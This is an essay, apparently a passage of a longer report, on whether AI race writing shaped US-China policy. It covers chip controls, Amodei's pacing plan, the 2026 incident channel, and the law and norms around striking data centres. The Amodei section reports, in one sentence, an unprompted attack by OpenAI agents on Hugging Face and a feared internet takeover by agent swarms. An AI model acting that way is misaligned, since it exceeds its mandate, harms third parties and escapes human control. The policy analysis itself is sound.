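The administration's documents trace the Genesis Mission to other sources. The order cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, and a memo from the House Republican Policy Committee lists that plan and Trump's AI order of January 2025 as background. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, connects the mission with the plan's goal of building the world's largest and best scientific datasets for AI. The Manhattan Project was also an obvious comparison for the Department of Energy, since the order describes the project as a basis for founding the department and its laboratories. The White House's public summary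 of the order, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), names the Apollo programme as the inspiration instead.

The case for influence is therefore weaker at the later step. Aschenbrenner and the Commission recommended much the same thing within five months of each other, and one could plausibly have influenced the other. The Commission and the Genesis Mission share a belief in a race and a comparison to the Manhattan Project, but they have different purposes.

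Chip policy is a better test of the essays' influence. If officials had accepted that AGI was close and would decide everything, they should have tried hard to keep advanced chips from China. Under Trump, several argued the opposite. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy, said it was better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to be pushed into making its own. To him, winning the race meant getting the world to use American technology. These officials still spoke of a race, but they rejected the essays' argument that AGI was close and would decide everything.

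### Chips, money and new models

Competition would probably have grown even without these essays. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Microsoft put $13 billion into the company. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT and 20 months before *Situational Awareness*. A capable Chinese model was also harder for officials to ignore than an essay predicting one. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks cited it as proof that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order.

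Aschenbrenner's effect on investment is easier to trace than his effect on policy. Shortly after publishing his essay, he started a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Transformer puts its size at more than $1.5 billion. That is small compared with the hundreds of billions American companies were spending on data centres, and a fund that buys shares may do little to get more of them built.

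Writing may have had more influence at an earlier stage, though less visibly. Schmidt's commission recommended tighter export controls on chip-making equipment in 2021. Transformer cites a WIRED report that traced the key work on the 2022 controls to a few people who had overlapped at a Georgetown research centre and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Schmidt's commission. That someone who helped make the recommendation then took a government job, and the policy followed, is better evidence of influence than two similar phrases in documents a year apart. Even so, people who already wanted the controls could have taken those jobs to bring them about, in which case the commission's report mostly recorded what they thought.

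Even if race writing didn't start a race, it could have made one harder to stop. Industry groups used the threat of China to argue against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. One campaign website, paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued that allied democracies should scale up AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips, though in 2026 he called for a slower pace. Some of these people were defending business interests, and some no doubt believed what they said. Either way, they gave officials a reason to see restraint as a concession to China. Companies had other reasons to oppose SB 1047, so no one can say whether it would have survived without the argument.

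### A forecast whose authors hope to be wrong

In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about a race to superintelligence. In the story, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In mid-2026 China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, gives in to hawks who say he can no longer ignore the race, and begins merging the country's AI research around one company, DeepCent. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and humanity dies out, and another in which the Americans slow down and things go fairly well.

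Kokotajlo and his co-authors described the scenario in *AI 2027* as their best guess, "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, they observed that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and added, "We emphatically are not doing this". They hoped the scenario would not happen. *AI 2027* would do the most good by helping to prevent what it depicts, whereas Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang wanted their account of MAIM to be self-fulfilling.

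Saffron Huang, who works on the societal effects of AI at Anthropic, thought it could have the opposite effect. In a post quoted in *Hyperstition*, an essay about the controversy, she wrote that the group's actions "make it more likely to come to pass". She accused them of making frightening outcomes seem unavoidable while burying their assumptions and the points at which people could intervene. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a podcast about the dispute, she said a friend who worked in AI safety had found the scenario depressing and discouraging. If the people most inclined to resist a race give up, a race becomes more likely.

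According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied to her post that his group didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but didn't expect to influence events that much. He said the group planned to publish a positive vision and policy proposals later, because people would understand these better once they saw where the world was heading. He also thought a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to pull strings. Huang thought Kokotajlo underrated his influence, and asked why the group hadn't waited to publish the forecast and proposals together.

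Kokotajlo gave a fuller answer to the journalist Jasmine Sun in *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* on jasmi.news. He was seriously worried that AI companies would use *AI 2027* in pitches to investors and to justify cutting corners on safety, with China as the excuse. The thought kept him up at night "a bit". But he expected companies to find a justification for what they already wanted to do, with or without his scenario. He compared staying silent to sitting in a bus heading for a cliff and saying nothing in case the driver accelerates.

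He can consistently say that the scenario is too weak to speed up the companies and hope that it will help stop them, if the two effects work on different readers. People who run AI companies already expect something like the scenario, so they learn little from it, while most voters have never thought about it. For the public, a forecast of disaster can be a reason to demand that companies slow down. But governments may read the same scenario and conclude that China will soon commit itself fully to AGI, which could make them think it less likely that China will hold back.

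Around a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in its first few weeks, according to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, and the columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about it for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Vice President JD Vance later told Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, given the arms race, and Vance said he didn't know. His answer fits both Kokotajlo's hopes and Huang's fears, since he took the danger seriously enough to call it a good question but wouldn't say that the country could stop.

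The DeepCent story had not come true by spring 2026, when Transformer reported that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralise computing power. That is weak evidence either way, because China's leader does not begin the merger in the scenario until mid-2026. Kokotajlo has since published the kind of proposal that Huang asked for. He discussed it on a Lawfare podcast, whose hosts describe an imagined future in which the United States and China become very open with each other about AI research so that neither feels forced to race.

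### What Washington said in 2026

The Trump administration set out its basic position in the Action Plan of July 2025, which opens by stating that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. When the plan came out, Samm Sacks, a researcher at New America, was at a conference in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said it made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared this kind of feedback, but this is a single remark about an official plan, not an essay.

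In spring 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel in Washington with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulating AI. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote on X that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any country except the United States set the global standard. Like the race essayists, Bessent treated falling behind as the main danger. But he was talking about who would write the rules, as Krishnan and Sacks talked about who would sell the technology. He did not claim that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest.

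The following week, The Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI, with Bessent leading for the United States. In September, Reuters reported that they had agreed to hold a dialogue, which Washington called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Officials who had recently dismissed imminent AGI were now using the essayists' vocabulary. They may not have got it from the essays, because Altman had been saying publicly for some time that OpenAI was aiming for superintelligence.

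The prospect of talks didn't end the race language. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, finds that only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence. If so, the American government is now the most important source of the writing Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about. Its statements are more likely than any essay to change what Beijing expects, because the government controls the chips, budgets and export rules that would make them true.

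## Can authors without state power set expectations between states?

Essayists control no budgets or export rules, so their writing has to work through people who do. A text can settle what two governments expect of each other only if officials on both sides have read it and each side knows that the other has. The text must also offer one option that stands out. Because an outsider can't commit a state, someone in office must be able to adopt that option and see a reason to.

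### How outside ideas reach officials

Peter Haas argued in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) that outside experts gain influence when leaders face an unfamiliar problem and ask them what is happening and where their country's interests lie. An epistemic community is a network of recognised experts who share certain values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Their influence lasts if they get government posts. In an earlier study of an agreement to clean up the Mediterranean, Haas found that the countries where the experts gained access to decision-making became the agreement's strongest supporters. If members of one network advise two rival governments, both governments may come to expect the same thing.

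Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) describes how "norm entrepreneurs" promote standards of behaviour that most governments don't yet accept. These campaigners win over some governments, and once enough have joined, others follow for the sake of their reputation. Finnemore and Sikkink thought this second wave rarely starts before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. They also thought some states are critical, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. More than 70 countries, over a third of the world's total, have joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of them has nuclear weapons. An agreement about superintelligence would have at least two critical states, the United States and China.

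### The hotline

Schelling is often credited with the idea of a direct line between Washington and Moscow. His article *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in September 1960, discussed how a nuclear war could start by accident. In 1961 he chaired a committee for the Kennedy administration on war by accident, miscalculation and surprise, which let him press his ideas on officials directly.

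Others have at least as good a claim as Schelling to credit for the direct line between Washington and Moscow. In March 1960, six months before Schelling's article, Jess Gorkin, the editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, published an open letter asking Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for such a line. Gorkin also lobbied Khrushchev and both of that year's presidential candidates. Gerard Smith, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, made a similar proposal within the government. Objections from other diplomats, the American military and Moscow delayed the idea.

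The Cuban missile crisis then showed both governments the danger of having no direct line. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a long message in which Khrushchev offered terms. The two countries signed an agreement in June 1963 and opened the line, which used teleprinters rather than telephones, at the end of August.

Schelling therefore deserves part of the credit, probably more for his committee work than for his article. The writers made sure the idea was available when officials wanted it, as Hendrycks hoped to do for AI by leaving "something lying around". The idea was also easy to accept, because a government that installed its end of the line while the other refused would have wasted only a few machines, and neither could gain by refusing while the other connected.

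### Four authors ask NATO for a promise

In the spring of 1982, Gerard Smith tried again, this time from outside government. He wrote *Nuclear Weapons and the Atlantic Alliance* for *Foreign Affairs* with McNamara; McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson; and George Kennan, the diplomat who first set out the policy of containing the Soviet Union. They asked NATO to consider promising never to use nuclear weapons first, and to strengthen its conventional forces so that it could safely make that promise.

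Officials noticed the article. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, attacked the idea of a no-first-use pledge in a speech just as the article came out, and four West Germans, including a former defence minister, replied in the next issue. The rule "never first" also stood out as clearly as any rule about nuclear weapons could. But NATO still depended on the threat of first use, and the German authors feared that giving it up would make a conventional war on their territory more likely. NATO has never adopted the pledge.

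Two months after the four Americans' article appeared, the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The article may not have prompted the promise, since the Warsaw Pact had proposed a treaty against first use in 1976 and Moscow had its own military and propaganda reasons.

McNamara privately opposed first use of nuclear weapons while in office. By the time he published that view, he had a worldwide audience but could no longer set policy.

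### A president agrees with an op-ed

*A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* appeared in The Wall Street Journal in January 2007. Its authors were George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Sam Nunn, who had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. Two were Republicans and two were Democrats, and none was known as a pacifist.

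This time a president took up the idea. In Prague in April 2009, Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking "the peace and security of a world without nuclear weapons", though he said it might not happen in his lifetime. He received the four authors at the White House the following month. In September he chaired a UN Security Council meeting that unanimously endorsed the aim, which put Russia and China on record too.

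The op-ed plausibly made it safer for Obama to express a view he already held, since opponents would have had trouble calling Kissinger naive about nuclear weapons. Obama had criticised the nuclear arms race in a student magazine in 1983.

The United States kept a large nuclear arsenal after Obama's speech endorsing the goal of zero. Its stockpile fell from 5,113 warheads in 2009 to about 3,800 in 2017, a smaller proportional cut than under George W. Bush, who never adopted that goal but reduced the stockpile by about half. Obama's treaty with Russia, New START, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but to win the Senate's approval he also promised to spend heavily on modernising American warheads and the factories that make them. The treaty expired in February 2026.

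Zero nuclear weapons is a clear goal, but it would be hard to maintain. In 2009 Schelling objected, in *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?*, that disarmed countries would keep plans to rebuild their weapons quickly. In any serious crisis, each would fear that another had already started, and the first to finish could dictate terms. In the hold-back-or-race game, this means the payoff for racing alone grows as the weapons disappear. The op-ed had proposed intermediate steps, such as taking missiles off high alert, but a government could adopt any of them, or praise the goal, without giving its rival much reason to expect it to do the rest.

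### A chief executive asks for a slowdown

Amodei is a different kind of outsider, because he can't commit the United States but can commit Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. His *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, set out a plan for slowing AI development. He proposed slowing down because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the entire internet.

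His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company would give outside assessors, such as the research organisation METR, lasting access like that of employees. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they would report incidents.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
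- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators, who could publish findings without its editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information but not unfavourable conclusions. The article adds that letting others watch is not the same as slowing down, and that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, made every real slowdown depend on somebody else. Companies would need an antitrust exemption from the US government before they could discuss limits with each other. Globally, Amodei suggested a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compared with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thought barely achievable.

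### What the other companies matched

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied, "Dario is right." Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the newsletter writer Alberto, lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter. Several rivals thus backed the principle, but only OpenAI is known to have made a matching pledge, and only on evaluators.

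That pledge could matter for the rest of the plan. In the hold-back-or-race game, a company slows down only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival's promise to slow down is honest. Evaluators inside the rival catch a broken promise with probability d and never accuse an honest company. If they report no violation, the chance that the promise is honest rises to

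0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − d)).

When evaluators catch half of all violations (d = 0.5), this is 75 per cent, which is enough to make joint restraint possible between companies that begin with some trust. If the starting figure is 30 per cent, which may be generous for Washington and Beijing, evaluators have to catch about four violations in five. Nobody has proposed putting American assessors inside Chinese laboratories on those terms, or Chinese assessors inside American ones.

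Amodei also argues that one company's conduct can spread to others without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he wrote that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a commentary in his newsletter, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but notes that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much a practice mattered to them. He also objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set its example, which pushes its rivals to race too. It does so even though Amodei accepts that a company can still influence others, if less strongly, without being in the lead.

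Companies and the government had taken some steps by then. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls and an external auditor, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Amodei wrote that it advocated steps similar to his first one, and that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. His November essay also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and evaluators, limit how fast AI can improve itself, and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed training, which goes beyond allowing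 itself to be monitored. But the companies had announced no common limit on the pace of progress, and Congress had not passed the legislation Amodei wanted.

### Trump says no, then agrees to talk

Trump rejected the slowdown three times in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). He told reporters at his Irish golf resort that whoever wins with AI wins. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Vice President Vance said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" when companies begged the government to regulate them, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). Altman had said that pacing would need the government's help with international coordination,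 according to CityNews' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026), but Trump, who had the power to act, refused.

If Trump believes his slogan, no reassurance about China will persuade him to hold back, because he has too much to gain from winning alone. The essay's third step has a similar problem in Beijing. Amodei wants to negotiate with China while keeping advanced chips from it. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which attacked the proposal as an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers". The proposal is a poor focal point if one government sees it as mutual restraint and the other sees it as containment.

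Yet on 25 September, 13 days after the essay, the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a Super Intelligence Dialogue and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, Beijing said the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording about "super intelligence", but it used "artificial intelligence" in its own statement.

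The essay was probably less influential than its timing suggests. The two governments had been considering official talks since the spring. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations just before the summit, and InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) describes Scott Bessent working on the incident channel at the preparatory meetings. The Biden administration had also discussed AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. Amodei and his supporters may have made the subject more urgent, but no official has credited them with the agreement. Amodei applauds the White House for the agreement in his second essay.

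The agreement also contains little of what he asked for. It doesn't limit the speed of development or provide for inspections. InfoCom notes that the White House didn't say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to disclose. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

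The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline. Neither government has to give up an advantage to use it, and each benefits if it can explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. Pacing is closer to a no-first-use pledge, because it requires a government to give up something it thinks it needs. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

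### From Washington to Shenzhen

Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the following week. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

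After Trump and Xi met on 19 November, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it doesn't mention a promise about military decisions. These statements don't show whether the two leaders expect the same thing of each other.

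This promise also has an earlier source, a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version extends the principle to other military decisions. It has the advantage of being simple, since a human is either involved or not, but a government could satisfy it by having an officer approve whatever a machine recommends.

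Disputes over chips and export controls remained after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They were expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Has any official adopted MAIM?

As of early December 2026, there is no documented case of an American or Chinese official publicly adopting MAIM. Neither government has announced that it would sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence or said that it expects rivals to sabotage its own. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins comes close to contradicting the doctrine, which holds that rivals would not let anybody win.

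The incident channel partly matches what Hendrycks and Khoja recommended, since they also wanted the two governments to talk. But they wanted each government to tell the other which projects it would sabotage and how it would escalate, while the channel is meant to calm a crisis after an incident. Governments had reasons to want such a channel whether or not anyone had written about MAIM.

Officials might accept the argument privately without admitting it. An American president who announced a readiness to attack Chinese laboratories would invite Beijing to make the same threat against American laboratories, and would alarm the companies that own them. If officials have accepted the argument privately, MAIM could already influence secret planning. That influence would be hard to detect, and it would not give the two governments the common knowledge that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang said the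 regime needs to be stable.

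## What do public calls to strike or sabotage data centers do to norms?

No government has publicly threatened to attack a rival's data centres to keep it from building superintelligence, but since 2023 several writers have argued that governments should be prepared to carry out such attacks. Even if no state adopts their proposals, these essays could weaken the norms that help restrain governments. Most governments today would regard bombing a data centre as an outrage, as Wildeford and Delaney pointed out in their criticism of MAIM, but it could become more acceptable if officials get used to discussing it as one option among others.

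### A sentence about airstrikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known of these calls in TIME in March 2023. An open letter had just asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky thought this far too little, because he expected a superhumanly intelligent AI built under anything like current conditions to kill everyone on Earth. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If intelligence reports showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of AI chips, he wrote, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

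Yudkowsky also wrote that diplomats should rank preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. Vice ran the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and some opponents claimed that he wanted to drop nuclear weapons on data centres. In notes he added within two days, he answered that he meant a conventional strike, that any nuclear risk would come from the target's retaliation, and that the taboo on using nuclear weapons first should stay. The headline is a defensible, if unfriendly, reading of how he ranked the two disasters, but the claim that he wanted nuclear strikes is false.

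He returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), where he distinguished force that a state uses under a known rule from violence by individuals. He wants state force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the penalty for not paying taxes. He also put diplomacy before the airstrike, which the sentence in TIME had not done. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he wrote, the United States and China should tell it to shut the site down, and should destroy it only if it refused.

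### Enforcing a treaty and sabotaging a rival

MIRI's governance team has since drafted a treaty along these lines, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would sign first. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. They would also have 120 days to move every group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared sites that inspectors could monitor.

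Article XII of the draft would let members act on credible evidence that any state or group was trying to build superintelligence, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). They could use trade restrictions, visa bans and appeals to the UN Security Council, but could turn to cyber or military attacks only in an emergency or after exhausting the alternatives. An attacker would have to limit harm to bystanders, explain its reasons publicly and stop once the target stopped. An Executive Council would review whether the attack had been necessary, proportionate and properly targeted. But the council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide unanimously, so either could presumably block a finding against itself.

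MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to a defensive military alliance between former enemies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) admit in the conference proceedings version of their paper that the political will for the agreement doesn't yet exist.

The draft treaty and MAIM both rely on data centres that other states can find and disable. Abecassis, who wrote a critique of MAIM for MIRI, helped to write the draft, which says that gathering chips into known sites has the benefit of making them easier to disable, so that anyone who cheats has less hope of success. Under a treaty, the attacker has accepted the same limit as everyone else, whereas under MAIM a state may sabotage a rival for doing what it would like to do itself, and it decides alone when the rival has gone too far.

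| | Who may be attacked | What the attacker has promised | Possible legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Treaty, against a member** | A state that signed the ban and broke it | To obey the same ban | The member's earlier consent, if it still stands |
| **Treaty, against an outsider** | A state that never signed | To obey the same ban | Security Council approval, or a disputed claim of self-defence |
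| **MAIM** | Any rival that seems close to AI dominance | Nothing, unless the rivals agree on limits | A disputed claim of self-defence |

Yudkowsky's original example was an attack on a state that hadn't signed the agreement, so calling it treaty enforcement is a little generous. He conceded in his notes that agreements normally bind only their signatories and that striking a non-signatory would be extraordinary.

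### What the law allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A government that published a MAIM red line backed by airstrikes might therefore break the law before it launched anything. The rule doesn't apply to an essayist who publishes the same red line, because the Charter binds states.

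The UN Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force under Chapter VII, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think this right covers an attack that is about to happen, but few extend it to a danger that may develop over years.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They were responding to Rehman and colleagues' complaint that threats of sabotage are "unilateral and coercive". Training a model isn't an armed attack in any ordinary sense, so their case depends on a very broad reading of "imminent armed attack". When judging imminence, some international lawyers consider whether a state would get another chance to defend itself, which is the strongest legal point in MAIM's favour.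 But a state could make the same claim about almost any military technology in which it had fallen behind.

MIRI cites Chapter VII of the UN Charter as a precedent for lawful military action. But that chapter gives the power to authorize such action to the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all have vetoes. The United States and China couldn't transfer that power to a body of their own, because Article 103 makes members' Charter obligations override those in other treaties. A state that signed MIRI's agreement might be held to have consented to strikes on its own territory, though lawyers would dispute whether it could later withdraw that consent.

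Once a war has started, a different body of law applies, and attackers may aim only at military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction would bring a definite advantage. A data centre that trains a commercial chatbot is normally a civilian object. One that also processes military intelligence may be a lawful target, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians who depend on it. Scher and colleagues mention in their draft that other agreements might prefer to treat AI data centres as military facilities. That could make enforcement easier but could also expose the sites to attack in wars unrelated to superintelligence.

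In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, also agreed on voluntary norms for cyberattacks. Under one of these, states should not breach their legal obligations by intentionally damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public. Each government decides what it counts as critical, and Britain added data centres to its list in 2024. A data centre used only for training AI models might not qualify, since its failure would not disrupt services such as banks or hospitals. The norm would still make it awkward for governments that had endorsed it to take the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder.

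### How a norm weakens

Norms usually weaken in stages. First, someone publicly argues for an act that officials had treated as out of the question. Then a state does it and gives a reason. If other governments condemn the act, they show one another that they still expect restraint, and the norm may strengthen. If they accept the reason or stay silent, another state can cite it to justify its own actions.

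Attacks on nuclear sites show how such a change can happen. In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, and Israel claimed to be defending itself against a future Iraqi bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. In 2002, George W. Bush's administration argued in its National Security Strategy that the idea of an imminent threat had to be adapted to enemies with weapons of mass destruction. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments protested.

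In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. Russia and China condemned the strikes, but the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for others. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said he did not agree that the American strikes had broken international law.

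Between 1981 and 2025, the response to such attacks went from unanimous condemnation to open approval by some leaders. The norm may have weakened, but the cases also differ in other respects. The day before Israel attacked Iran, the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations, so Western leaders' approval may reflect only their judgment of Iran.

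Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran had promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas no state has promised not to build superintelligence. Unlike China and Russia, Iran also couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. States that signed MIRI's treaty would be promising not to build superintelligence.

The aftermath of past strikes on nuclear sites is also discouraging. Within days of the American bombing, Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors had been watching its programme. Yudkowsky cites the Osirak raid as a precedent and thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the raid instead pushed Iraq into a larger, secret weapons programme. MAIM needs rival projects to stay visible, but bombing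 seems to have made the programmes in both countries less visible. Hendrycks and Khoja might reply that a large data centre is much harder to bury than a centrifuge hall.

Nobody publicly justified the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges, so other states had no justification to accept or reject. Experts widely attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially admitted it. In 2012, different malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco, and American officials suspected Iran. If so, Iran may have been imitating Stuxnet, but it had other reasons to hurt a Saudi company. Secret sabotage may weaken a norm by showing that states can break it with few consequences, but it also lets governments keep professing the norm in public.

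Hendrycks and Khoja write that norms "should shift" and become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it in the name of self-preservation", where "it" is the creation of superintelligence. "Should" could mean that this shift would be good or only that it is likely. The passage's heading, which predicts that norms will adapt to strategic realities, fits the second meaning better. Either way, the published passage is the kind of argument that begins a change in norms, though whether the change goes further depends on what states do.

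### The strikes in the Gulf

States have already attacked data centres, though not to stop an AI project. At the start of March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones "directly struck" two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, and damaged a third in Bahrain by landing nearby. AWS confirmed the damage, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a giant cloud company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

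The attacks interrupted banking, payments and delivery apps in the region. Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had hit the Bahrain site deliberately, to identify the role of such centres in supporting "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence tasks. AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not known whether the strikes affected any military computing.

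Fars's wording is odd as a legal defence, at least in translation. An attacker has to establish that a target is military before striking it, so attacking a building to find out what it does would not meet that requirement.

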